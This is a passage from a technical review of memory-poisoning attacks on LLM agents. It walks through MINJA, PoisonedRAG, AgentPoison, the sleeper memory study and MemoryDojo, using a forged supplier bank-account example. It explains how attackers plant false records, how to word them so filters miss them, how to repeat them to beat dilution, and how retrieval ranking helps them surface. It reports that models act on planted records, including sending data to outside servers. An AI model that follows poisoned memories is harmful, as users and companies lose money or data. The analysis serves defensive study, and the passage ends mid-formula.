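Dash and colleagues write that on OpenClaw, attacks with a detectable pattern did better than those without one, and the group averages support this (about 44% against 20%). But some individual results are odd. The plainest attack, a command to save something, got into OpenClaw's store less often than a false account of a past success, and on Hermes-Agent it had the lowest write rate of the six. This channel is supposed to store whatever it is instructed to store, but it mostly did not. Perhaps training has made the model less likely to follow the most obvious commands, though the benchmark can't confirm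 this.

Other models may give quite different results. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-attack comparison in which write rates ranged from 99.8% with GPT-5.5 to 64.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the models managed their own memories. MPBench also simplifies how text reaches the model. For email, Slack and web browsing, it put the attacker's text in a labeled block next to the user's question, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A real assistant would fetch a message through a tool, possibly with no such label. The warning should make the attacks harder, but putting the text directly in front of the model guarantees that the model reads it, so it is unclear whether the simplification makes the attacks more or less successful.

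### When the agent writes the false record itself

The attacker in MPBench has to slip text into something the agent reads. In MINJA, an attack designed by Dong and colleagues, the attacker is another user of the agent and can simply ask it questions. The agents they studied save past questions as examples, along with the reasoning used to answer them. When a new question arrives, the application retrieves the most similar examples, and the model imitates them.

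In the medical version, the attacker asks an ordinary question about one patient and adds a false claim that directs the agent to another patient's data. The agent accepts the claim, writes it into its reasoning and answers from the wrong data. The application then saves the question with that reasoning. The attacker includes less of the claim in each later query, because the agent now retrieves its earlier answers and repeats the false step. Eventually the store contains an ordinary question paired with false reasoning that the agent wrote. When a real user asks about the same patient, the application gives the agent this record as an example to follow.

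This sequence does not require the agent to obey a command to save. Two of the three agents that Dong and colleagues attacked saved every interaction, while the third, a shopping agent, saved only work that had gone correctly. In their general setting, a user's feedback determines whether the agent saves a record, but that is a weak safeguard here because the user giving the feedback may be the attacker.

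They reported two rates. The first is the rate of successful injections, meaning the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning. The second is the share of later questions about the victim, from a separate set, that the agent answered with the false reasoning. Its denominator includes all of these questions, whether or not every earlier injection had worked.

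| Task | Model | Attacker's queries that produced a false record | Later questions answered with false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, wrong patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, wrong medication | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, wrong product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, wrong product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, wrong answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
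| Exam questions, wrong answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |
| Average | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

Each row covers nine pairs of a victim and a substitute, such as two patients or two products. Performance on unrelated questions barely changed in the hospital and shopping tasks, so staff using the agent for anything else would have had little reason to suspect it. Performance fell by ten points on the exam questions. Dong and colleagues think this is because too few of the five examples the agent retrieved for each question were honest.

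Some conditions favored the attacker. The stores were almost empty at the start, with four honest records for the hospital agent and none for the others. The attacker sent 10 or 15 queries for each victim, mixed with 30 or 50 queries from other users. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of honest queries. On the wrong-patient task, the rate for later questions fell from 68.9% with 25 honest queries to 31.1% with 100, and the write rate fell from 100% to 82.2%. On the medication and shopping tasks, the rate for later questions stayed above 80%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients look so alike that honest records crowd out the false ones. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the attack separately in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* and found that its success dropped sharply when the store already held correct records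 about the victim.

The main experiments also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, and newer models may question a claim that one patient's data has moved to another's file. But newer models may not be harder to mislead, since GPT-4o was easier to mislead than GPT-4 on the shopping task. The larger limitation is that MINJA needs shared memory. In an office whose staff share one set of notes, an employee with a grudge against Acme could spend an afternoon asking the assistant about Acme's payments and adding that they now go elsewhere. The finance department would then be using the corrupted notes.

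### Commands and plausible facts

Planted records generally read either as commands, such as an instruction to copy a certain address on all correspondence with a client, or as facts, such as Acme's new account. Dash and colleagues sort attacks in a similar way, by whether the raw text has a pattern that software could detect. They put the repeated claims in the detectable group because repetition is a pattern, even though each sentence alone may look like an ordinary statement.

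A filter can recognize a command by its form, since a command instructs the reader to do something and often uses words like "always" or "from now on". A supplier has little legitimate reason to tell a customer's assistant what to remember, so the filter can flag such a sentence in a supplier's email without knowing anything about Acme.

A false fact has no such form. If Acme really did change banks, its email might match the forgery in every word except the account number. A filter strict enough to block the forgery would also block the genuine update, which the assistant should save. False records about users pose a similar problem, because a preference can look reasonable and only the user knows that it isn't theirs.

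Torres and colleagues measured the difference by writing each attack as both a command and a description. When they asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the commands and 6% of the descriptions. DataFilter, a model trained to remove injected instructions, flagged no attacks of either kind. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only 16 scenarios, but a gap as large as the ChatGPT model's is unlikely to be due to chance. Dash and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for all four detectors they tested without retraining.

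A false fact is even harder to spot once it is saved. A person scrolling through a store of supplier notes might notice an instruction to copy a stranger on every email, but the new account resembles the delivery days and payment terms around it. Software that compares embeddings has the same difficulty. Dong and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their false records alongside honest ones and found the two sets so mixed together that they judged simple filtering by similarity unworkable.

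MPBench, however, suggests that planting plausible facts is a less dependable attack. OpenClaw saved them in 8.33% of cases, and only 5.93% of those saved changed its later behavior. If it ran all 600 cases of this kind, that is roughly 50 saved records and three changed responses. Even on Hermes-Agent, saved facts altered later behavior about half as often as saved commands did. A selective agent seems to treat an unsolicited fact as background and ignore it.

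This is only limited reassurance, because the assistants in Torres and colleagues' study saved nearly every message they received, and such an assistant would have stored the forged Acme email too. Torres and colleagues also found that descriptive attacks were much weaker when they required the agent to exceed limits the user had set, such as by sending email without review, apparently because the agents treated the text as optional guidance. But paying Acme at the wrong account would not exceed such a limit, because the assistant has permission to look up the supplier's details and would be doing so at an employee's request.

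## How similarity search brings a corrupted record back

The false record about Acme's bank account can mislead someone only after an employee asks a question, the application searches the store, and the record is among the few returned. The attacker takes no part in that search. The result depends on how close the record's embedding is to the question's, and on what else the assistant has saved about Acme.

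### Cosine similarity and the top-k rule

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query q and a record r, the formula is:

sim(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ × ‖r‖)

The upper part is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The lower part multiplies the lengths of the two lists, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If every embedding has length 1, the lower part is 1 and the similarity is the dot product.

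Under the top-k rule, the application scores the records against the query and returns the k with the highest scores. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an employee asks "Where do I pay Acme?", the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the store holds three records.

| Record | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acme is paid on 30-day terms" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
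| "Acme's invoices are now paid to a new account", with the attacker's number | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.768 + 0.168 + 0 | 0.936 |
| "Priya's birthday is on 9 June" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

With k = 2, the search returns the payment terms and the corrupted record. The payment terms rank higher, but they don't include where to send the money, so only the corrupted record answers the question.

Now suppose the store also holds a genuine record of Acme's account, with the embedding (0.707, 0.707, 0). It scores 0.99 and ranks first. The payment terms drop to second and the corrupted record to third, so a search with k = 2 no longer returns the corrupted record. With k = 3, the model would receive two different account numbers for the same supplier.

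A record comes back only if fewer than k other records score higher, regardless of the size of the store. Adding ten thousand records about birthdays wouldn't affect whether the corrupted record comes back, but adding a single closer record about Acme's account could push it out of the results.

A request for a birthday message has the embedding (0, 0, 1), so it scores 1 against the birthday record and 0 against every record about Acme. A search with k = 2 would still return an Acme record in second place, because it always returns k records, however poor the match. A minimum score prevents this, and in a store of realistic size, better matches would take second place. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar contrast. Planted records came back in 90–98% of tests on related requests and 3–18% of tests on unrelated ones, although a model chose the records instead of a vector search.

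Whether a search finds a record therefore depends as much on the wording of the request as on the wording of the record. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the application searches once before each session, using the user's request as the query. If an employee writes "please clear today's invoices" without naming Acme, the search might miss both the genuine account and the false one. An assistant that searches again after opening Acme's invoice could find either.

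### Approximate search, weights and filters

An approximate search examines only the part of the store where close matches are likely, so it occasionally misses a record that belongs in the top k. These misses don't depend on whether a record is true. If the search misses the genuine account record, the corrupted one moves up from third place to second and is returned.

Some applications, such as Generative Agents, add weights for recency or importance to the similarity score. Suppose the office assistant adds 0.1 to the score of anything saved in the past week. The new, corrupted record rises to 1.036 and overtakes the genuine one at 0.99. A weight for importance could have the same effect, since a change of bank details looks more important than most notes. The corrupted record loses its bonus and returns to third place after a week, but if the next payment to Acme is due in three days,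 it will still rank above the genuine one then.

Ranking weights can also help defend against an attacker. Sunil and colleagues tried ranking records by estimated trustworthiness as well as similarity, but this defense depends on the estimate being accurate.

Filtering by user restricts the search to records labeled with the current user. This would stop attacks between users, such as MINJA, but not the forged email, because the false record comes from the employee's own session. If a colleague's session saved Acme's real account details, the filter would hide them from this employee and might even help the forger, because fewer records would compete with the false one.

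### Being retrieved and being believed

For an attack to work, the search must retrieve the corrupted record, and the record must then change the model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) stated these two requirements formally for document search in *PoisonedRAG*. The retrieval condition is that the attacker's text must be among the k texts most similar to the target question. The generation condition is that the model must give the attacker's answer when that text is its only context. They reason that a text that can produce the answer alone will probably still do so alongside other passages.

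The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would match it almost perfectly but give the model no false answer to repeat. Similarly, the record of Acme's payment terms ranks first for the question about where to pay but doesn't answer it. The corrupted record satisfies both conditions, at least until the genuine account record arrives.

Zou and colleagues' generation condition is a little too simple for stored memory because it tests the corrupted text alone. When a model receives only the false account number, nothing in its context contradicts it. But the model may also receive the genuine number, and the condition doesn't establish which one it will use.

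An attacker may need to add only a few texts. In one experiment on Natural Questions, a standard question set for testing such systems, researchers added five malicious texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 ordinary ones. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, even though the attacker could not read the collection or query the language model or the retriever. Five earlier attacks tested for comparison all stayed below 70%.

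They assumed that the attacker could get the texts into the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia pages before somebody copied them. The attacker also controlled the exact wording of each text. An outsider who emails the office assistant has less control, because the memory writer may reword or drop the claim. Rewording doesn't necessarily hurt the attacker, though, because a memory writer tends to produce short statements about a single subject, and a short statement about Acme's account should lie close to questions about that account.

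Chen, Xiang and colleagues applied the idea to agents in *AgentPoison* (2024). Their agents store each past request with the solution the agent used. The search compares a new request only with the stored requests, then returns the closest matches along with their solutions. A harmful solution stored with an ordinary request therefore ranks as high as an honest solution stored with an identically worded request.

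The planted pairs take effect when a user's request contains a trigger, a phrase the attacker chose in advance. The trigger moves the request's embedding into a region that contains the planted pairs and few legitimate ones. The embeddings of other requests don't change, so the agent handles them normally. Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and health records. Planted pairs made up less than 0.1% of each store. The search returned them in 82% of cases, the attack succeeded from end to end in 63%, and performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%.

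AgentPoison was an early demonstration, and its assumptions are strong. The attacker needs write access to the store and full access to the embedding model, although Chen and colleagues found that their triggers often worked on other embedding models. Somebody also has to put the trigger in the request. In the Acme case, the attacker would need an employee to type an unusual phrase, whereas the forged email needs only an ordinary question about paying a supplier. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but that is close to the figure for retrieval alone, so the 63% is a better guide to how often the whole attack worked.

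### How ten records took almost half the results

Srivastava and He showed that a planted record can come back often without any trigger. They tested the Data Interpreter, a data analysis agent in the open-source framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The agent's memory store held 110 records of past tasks, 100 harmless and 10 recommending unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation or sending data to an outside address. They then wrote 12 ordinary requests for work such as cleaning data, anonymizing it and preparing reports.

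For each request, the agent ran two searches and kept every record that appeared in the top three results of either. One search used embeddings, and the other used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Over the 12 requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were unsafe. Unsafe records made up 9% of the store, so the agent retrieved them about five times as often as their share would suggest.

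Srivastava and He attribute much of this to combining the two searches, because a planted record has to rank well in only one of them. That is true in principle, but their figures suggest a modest effect. Two searches with three results each could return up to six records per request, but the average was four, so the searches shared about two of their three results on average. Results for each search alone would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

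A simpler explanation is that a record can be a tiny share of the store but a large share of the results. Suppose the office assistant has 5,000 records and only three mention Acme's account, one of them false. The false record is 0.02% of the store, but if an employee asks about the account and k is 3, it is probably a third of the records the model receives. An attacker chooses what a planted record is about, and will naturally pick a question that people ask often and few existing records answer. In the PoisonedRAG test, the texts aimed at any one question were about one in 536,000 of the stored texts, but they competed only with passages similar to that question.

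Something similar probably happened in the MemoryGraft test. The unsafe records dealt with common tasks such as checking a file's structure and filling in missing values, and the 12 test requests involved much the same tasks. The 100 harmless records covered a wider range of work, including how to hand a finished analysis to a colleague, so only a few of them can have matched any one request as closely as the unsafe records did.

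The researchers wrote the harmless records, the unsafe records and the requests. The attacker's file built the entire store when the agent ran the code inside it, so the attacker chose the harmless records as well as the planted ones. A company whose agent had saved hundreds of real data-cleaning tasks might see a figure much lower than 47.9%. Srivastava and He acknowledge that their set of records was small and handmade, and that the attacker knew which files the agent would read. The paper describes the agent drifting into unsafe habits, but the researchers measured only retrieval, so the 47.9% counts records that came back, not tasks that the agent carried out unsafely.

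MemoryGraft's figure is also hard to compare with other retrieval rates because it is a share of retrieved records. Yang and colleagues count the share of later sessions in which at least one returned item contains the attacker's content, even in part or reworded. Pulipaka and colleagues count the share of planted records that a later session retrieves. MemoryGraft's 23 unsafe records could have come from all 12 requests or only some of them.

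### The January 2026 retest of MINJA

If a corrupted record has to outrank its neighbors to be retrieved, uncorrupted records about the same subject should protect a store by outranking it. Sunil and colleagues tested this effect, called dilution, in January 2026 by repeating the attack in which Dong and colleagues made a health-records agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

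Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and one test question, about the length of the first patient's last stay in intensive care. They wrote 50 differently worded versions of the attack. In the basic setup, the attacker sent two queries containing the false claim, and then the researchers asked the test question, which contained no part of the claim. The agent retrieved up to three stored records to use as examples.

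The attack was first run against an empty store, then against one with six honest records, two about the targeted patient and four on general health questions. The final test kept the six honest records, raised the attacker's queries to four, and let the agent retrieve more records.

| Honest records at the start | Attacker's queries | Records retrieved | Wrong-patient answers, GPT-4o-mini | Wrong-patient answers, Llama-3.1-8B |
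|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six legitimate records cut the attack's success rate from 62% to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini, and to zero on Llama. Doubling the attacker's queries without changing the number of records retrieved made no significant difference. Retrieving more records undid much of the protection, which fits the top-k rule, since a larger k lets in lower-ranked records.

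In the last row, the store would have held ten records if every attack started from the same six. Retrieving ten would then return the whole store, so the honest records couldn't keep any false one out. Yet GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly in only 38% of cases, against 62% when the store held no honest records. Honest records therefore seem to help both by taking up places in the results and by giving the model correct examples to follow when a false record is retrieved.

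The results for Llama support the same conclusion. Sunil and colleagues report that, with three records retrieved, it accepted nearly all of the false claims into memory but never gave the wrong patient's data. Their other measure, the injection success rate, is harder to interpret because they describe it in two ways. For Llama, they describe it as the share of false claims that the agent accepted. For GPT-4o-mini, they attribute its fall from 100% to 26.67% to false records being less likely to be selected for the test question, and only this second description treats the rate as a measure of retrieval.

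The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because many of the reported rates are not multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 attempts, so some runs must have had a different total. The test also used only one pair of patients, whereas Dong and colleagues used nine. The fall from 62% to under 7% is still large enough to take seriously, and it agrees with their finding that the wrong-patient attack weakened as honest queries accumulated.

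A larger problem is that this agent ranked records by edit distance instead of using embeddings. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The false records contained an extra passage that redirected the agent to a second patient's number, so they differed from the test question by more characters than short legitimate questions did.

This may explain an odd feature of the result. The agent retrieved three records, but the store held only two honest ones about the targeted patient, so the third had to be something else. If the false records usually stayed out, as the explanation for GPT-4o-mini implies, then a general health question often ranked above a false record about the right patient. That can easily happen when a search compares spelling, but an embedding search would be more likely to rank the record about the right patient first.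 The retest may therefore overstate how well a few honest records would protect a vector database.

Sunil and colleagues also argue that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital system, which holds millions of records. But a planted record competes only with records that resemble the later request. A patient admitted this morning has no earlier records in the store, so the first false record about that patient would compete with few others, however many other patients the store covers. The same applies to the tests in which Yang and colleagues load about 48 earlier conversations into the store before the attack, since ordinary conversations matter only if they resemble the later request.

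### When honest records don't protect

Dilution needs legitimate records that answer the same question, and often there aren't any. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), which proposes a defense with a provable limit on attack success, describes a test in which a handful of legitimate records gave almost no protection. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a more recent model than either in the MINJA retest, answered employees' questions about company policy at a fictional firm. Its store held ten legitimate policy entries, and the attacker added one false entry worded as a routine policy update. Each of the 15 scenarios had a correct answer and a false one that the attacker wanted. With no defense, the agent gave the false answer in 14 of them (93.3%).

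The difference from the retest probably lies in what the legitimate entries contained. Ten entries can't cover much of 15 policy questions. Sharma also notes that the agent tended to say, in various ways, that it didn't know when the false entry was missing from the model's context. That would make the false entry the only one with an answer, like the corrupted Acme record beside the payment terms. The store was also small, and the search returned five of its eleven entries, so an entry on the right subject was almost certain to be among them. Each scenario ran once, so 14 out of 15 is a rough figure.

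Sharma argues that no similarity threshold can solve this, because for any question somebody can write a fluent text that lies close to it. Adding one false claim to a long passage on the right subject changes the embedding only slightly, so the passage keeps its high score. This isn't a full proof, because it assumes that suitable texts always exist near a question, though that seems reasonable for everyday subjects. Sharma's attacker also writes the stored text himself, whereas an outsider who works through the memory writer depends on its rewording to keep both the subject and the claim.

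Repetition can also offset dilution. If the assistant saves the false account three times in slightly different words, a check for exact duplicates won't merge the records. In the example with k = 2, one genuine record would no longer be enough, because two of the false versions could outrank the payment terms and one would be retrieved with the genuine account.

A memory writer that can overwrite or delete records may also treat the attacker's claim as a correction and remove the genuine record that contradicts it, as the older version of Mem0 could. The corrupted record then moves back up to second place, and the next employee who asks where to pay Acme receives the payment terms and the attacker's account number.

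## How often a retrieved record changes what the model does

The employee asked where to pay Acme, and the search returned the payment terms and the attacker's account number. No harm follows if the model flags the number as suspect or leaves it out of its answer. The use rate is the share of cases in which a model acts on a corrupted record once the record is in its context window.

### Where the record appears

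An application can put retrieved records in the system prompt, beside the user's request, or in the result of a tool call. Hermes-Agent puts them in the system prompt, Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo benchmark puts them immediately before the user's request, and OpenClaw's model reads them after calling a search tool.

Commercial assistants are harder to inspect, so Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed their layouts, largely from leaked system prompts. In their versions, Claude's saved memories are in the same system message as Anthropic's instructions, while ChatGPT's are in a second system message. The leaked Gemini prompts showed no comparable way to write memories, so the researchers added a simple tool for this and listed the records at the end of the system prompt.

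Where a record appears in the prompt probably matters, as it did for the pirate note. If the assistant saves a claim from a stranger's email, that claim may later appear alongside the developer's own instructions. Claude's reconstructed prompt includes a warning that memories may be malicious and an instruction to ignore suspicious ones. These could help against a record with an instruction to copy a stranger on every email, but probably not against a plausible claim about Acme's account number.

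Pulipaka and colleagues argue that models act on planted records mainly because the records resemble useful background, such as a user's preference or a workplace rule. They call this contextual assimilation. Developers train assistants to use such background, and a good assistant would consider a user's diabetes when suggesting recipes. One of the false records in the study was a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. Following a record like that looks like a way of serving the user's request, so the model doesn't have to choose between them. In the Acme case, the employee wants an account number, and the record supplies one.

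### Write rates in the sleeper memory study

Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false record does nothing until a later request makes it relevant. They tested six models on 700 pairs of a harmless document and a false record that an attacker might want saved. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and program code. In 500 pairs, the false record concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances and was meant to influence what the assistant said. In the other 200, it was a false working rule, such as a requirement to send backups to an outside server, and was meant to influence how an agent used its tools.

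In each test, a user supplied a document containing the attacker's text and asked an ordinary question about it. The attacker's text followed a single reusable template. The attacker could not see the memory store, the system prompt or any later conversation. An attempt counted as a success only if another model judged that the saved record kept the attacker's meaning.

The researchers ran every test with both kinds of memory writer, the assistant itself and a separate manager with a prompt adapted from Mem0. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document, so it could save the false claim only if the reply included it. The same would apply to a claim in the forged Acme email.

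| Model | Conversation records, assistant saves | Conversation records, manager saves | Action records, assistant saves | Action records, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
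| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The separate manager lowered the write rate for every model, presumably because the attack then had to get past two components. The amount of protection depends on which model is the manager. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed the same conversations to five inexpensive managers, the write rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so an application with a more cautious manager would probably save fewer false records than the table suggests.

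The surrounding software also affects the assistant's decisions. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a setup modelled on ChatGPT and less in setups modelled on Claude or Gemini. Claude stayed comparatively resistant to false working rules even in more permissive setups. The researchers think this may come from its safety training.

When no record resulted, Claude often told the user that the document contained a hidden instruction and that it would not follow it, while the other models mostly answered the question without mentioning the attempt. Claude gave this warning in 41.9% of such cases for conversation records and 61.2% for action records when it controlled the saving. A warning gives someone a reason to examine the document. Without one, the user may send the file to a colleague whose assistant is easier to fool.

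### What the models did later

In the second half of the study, the researchers tested 200 conversation records and 200 action records in new sessions that did not include the original document. The conversation tests were chats of three to six turns, and the action tests gave an agent built on OpenClaw a task and some files in a simulated workspace. Half of the later requests were on a subject related to the planted record.

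Claude had saved so few action records during the attacks that its later behavior would have been impossible to measure. To get records for these sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues therefore asked each model directly to save each false record. They kept the model's wording, or used another model's wording if it refused. Claude saved only 56.5% of the action records even when asked directly, so in many of its later tests it was reading a record that it had declined to write.

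A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose which records to show. It nearly always returned the planted record when the request was related. On unrelated requests, it returned conversation records in 3–8% of tests and action records in 13–18%.

The researchers also tried a vector search over stores of 40 to 60 records, which was much less selective about action records. With k = 5, it returned action records for 98–99% of unrelated requests, but conversation records for only 3–6%. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to work requests being close in meaning to the planted work rules. The other records in the store were memories about a user, so a false rule about backups may have been the closest match for any request for work. A store full of genuine work rules would contain more close matches that could be returned instead.

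The next table gives the use rates as a share of the tests in which the planted record reached the model.

| Model | Conversation, related request | Conversation, unrelated request | Action, related request | Action, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
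| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

Related requests produced far higher rates in every column, which is the main evidence for contextual assimilation. The two GPT models were the hardest to influence in conversation but no harder than most when acting as agents. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 42% in conversation to 83% as an agent. Each figure comes from 100 tests and has a margin of error of up to ten points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

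The criterion for use differs between the two halves of the table. A conversation counted if the judging model detected even slight influence on the answer. For GPT-5.4, the judge found some influence in 21% of all conversation tests and strong influence in 16%. An agent test counted if the agent carried out or attempted the planted action. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 97.5% of agent cases. Agreement on conversations was weaker but still substantial.

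GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved records meant to leak private data less often than any other kind of action record. Once such a record was in place, though, all six models acted on it more often than on most other kinds, in 44–67% of tests with related and unrelated requests combined. A rule about where to archive finished files, for example, probably seems routine to an agent that is already archiving files. Agents doing server administration followed the planted record in 27 of 30 tests, compared with 5 of 54 for agents managing social media.

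An agent that didn't follow the record usually carried on with its task. Claude refused openly in 49 of the 134 agent tests in which it did not act on the record, but the other models refused in at most 12. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a false record stays in memory when a model ignores it, and it may fit a later request better.

### Multiplying the stages

An attack succeeds only if the application saves the record, retrieves it and acts on it, so the end-to-end success rate is the write rate times the retrieval rate times the use rate. For action records saved by a separate manager and followed by a related request, that rate is 0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 35%, for GPT-5.5 and 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

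| Model | Write rate, separate manager | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Product | Published end-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% | Not given |

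GPT-5.5 and Claude have fairly similar use rates, 79% and 60%, but their end-to-end rates differ by a factor of about eleven, almost entirely because Claude rarely saved the record. A use rate alone overstates the risk from one malicious document because it leaves out attempts that failed earlier. It is the right figure for a company that already knows its store is corrupted and wants to predict what its assistant will do. Even the end-to-end rates assume that somebody gives the assistant the malicious document and later asks it for something related.

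The last column comes from Pulipaka and colleagues' end-to-end analysis, which follows only the records that each model saved. Its label mentions an external memory manager, but there the phrase refers to the model that selects records for retrieval. The assistants probably saved their own records in these runs, because the write rates behind the column are 79% for GPT-5.5 and 3% for Claude. Multiplying the rates for each stage, using the write rates for assistants that save their own records, supports this reading. It gives 69% for GPT-5.5, 63% for Kimi and 57% for Gemini, all within five points of the published rates. GPT-5.4 fits badly, at 79% against a published 63%. The published 65% for GPT-5.5 and the 35% in the table therefore appear to describe two different designs, and an office assistant with a separate manager is closer to the one behind the 35%.

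Claude's published 3% represents three records in 100 attempts. The retrieval model returned all three, and Claude acted on all three. Three cases are too few to estimate a use rate, but they don't suggest that Claude is safer than the other models once a manipulated record is in memory.

In conversation, the published end-to-end rates for related requests ranged from 41.0% for GPT-5.4 to 73.9% for Gemini. For unrelated requests, the rates were 1% or less. In unrelated agent tasks, they reached 5% when a model selected the records and 11% when the application loaded every record into the context window. Loading every record is simple and never misses a useful note, but it also includes the false record in the model's context during unrelated tasks.

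Pulipaka and colleagues' best-known result is that planted records caused the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations. The full paper's abstract gives this range as a share of successful retrievals, while the conference version says "among successful injections", which would make it a share of saved records. The first is correct, because the paper defines the use rate as conditional on retrieval. The difference is small here, since retrieval was nearly certain on related requests. GPT-5.5's 79% of retrieved records is about 76% of saved ones. A more important limit is that the range covers only agent tasks with related requests. Averaged over related and unrelated requests, the use rates for agents run from 33% to 53%.

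### Why MemoryDojo's rates are lower

Yang and colleagues measured something close to a use rate in MemoryDojo, which gives an agent a series of tasks after a single poisoned tool result. In tests with simple attack texts and GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 23–24% of the later tasks that retrieved the planted content with four of the five memory systems, and in 14% with Mem0. These rates are well below the other study's 60–89%, though the two studies don't really contradict each other.

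Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the later tasks. For the related requests in the sleeper study, the researchers gave a model the attacker's goal and had it write a task on the same subject. MemoryDojo's tasks come from an existing benchmark and were not written with the attacker's goal in mind. In its office setting, the attacker wants the agent to email a fixed message to an outside address, and a later task may be to create a packing list for Hawaii, which has no obvious connection to that email. MemoryDojo's tasks therefore fall somewhere between the sleeper study's related and unrelated requests, and so do its rates. Yang and colleagues also found that agents acted on retrieved content less often when the later task was in a different domain from the attack.

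The two studies also count retrieval differently. MemoryDojo includes partial matches, so its denominator includes cases where the agent received only half an instruction, perhaps without the address or account number, and may have been unable to carry it out. The sleeper study used complete records, each a clear statement in a model's own words.

The wording of the attack had a large effect. When Yang and colleagues used texts refined for each memory system, the rates rose to between 29% and 64%. The highest was for Letta, up from 24% with a simple text. The top of MemoryDojo's range therefore overlaps the bottom of the sleeper study's, even though MemoryDojo's tasks were less favorable to the attacker.

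The choice of model mattered just as much. With Letta and the same refined texts, the rate was 64% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 37% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 15% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 6% for GPT-5.4 mini. Yang and colleagues had refined the texts against Luna, which may partly explain its higher rate, and they changed the memory system's model along with the agent's. A company can't apply a use rate from either study to its own assistant without knowing which model the assistant runs and what work it does.

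### The check on live products

Most of the sleeper study ran on reconstructions of commercial assistants that used leaked prompts, so mistakes in those prompts might have affected its results. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore tried some of the attacks by hand on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 with extended thinking, saved the false record in 24 of 25 attempts, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack worked in 22 of 25 attempts on Kimi K2.6.

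These results show that attacks which worked on the laboratory reconstruction usually worked on the real product too. They are not success rates for attacks on live products, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory. Claude, for example, had saved only 6.5% of action records and 64.2% of conversation records in the laboratory, and the real product is unlikely to be so much easier to fool. With 25 attempts for each assistant, the true rate of agreement for ChatGPT or Claude could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. The researchers tested only whether the products saved the false records, not how often ChatGPT or Claude later acted on them.

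## Why a corrupted memory does more harm than one bad reply

The forged email about Acme can harm the company twice. The assistant may repeat the attacker's account number to the employee who asked about the email, and the application may save the number in a record that misleads other people later. Lin and colleagues point out that the assistant may retrieve the record in any number of later sessions, or in none. Whether the record does more harm than the reply depends on how often the assistant retrieves and acts on it.

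### Adding up the later sessions

Let h be the harm done each time the assistant acts on the attacker's content, and p₀ the chance that it does so in the session where it first reads that content. The expected harm from that session is:

H₀ = p₀ × h

The expected harm from the record is a sum over the later sessions, numbered 1 to T:

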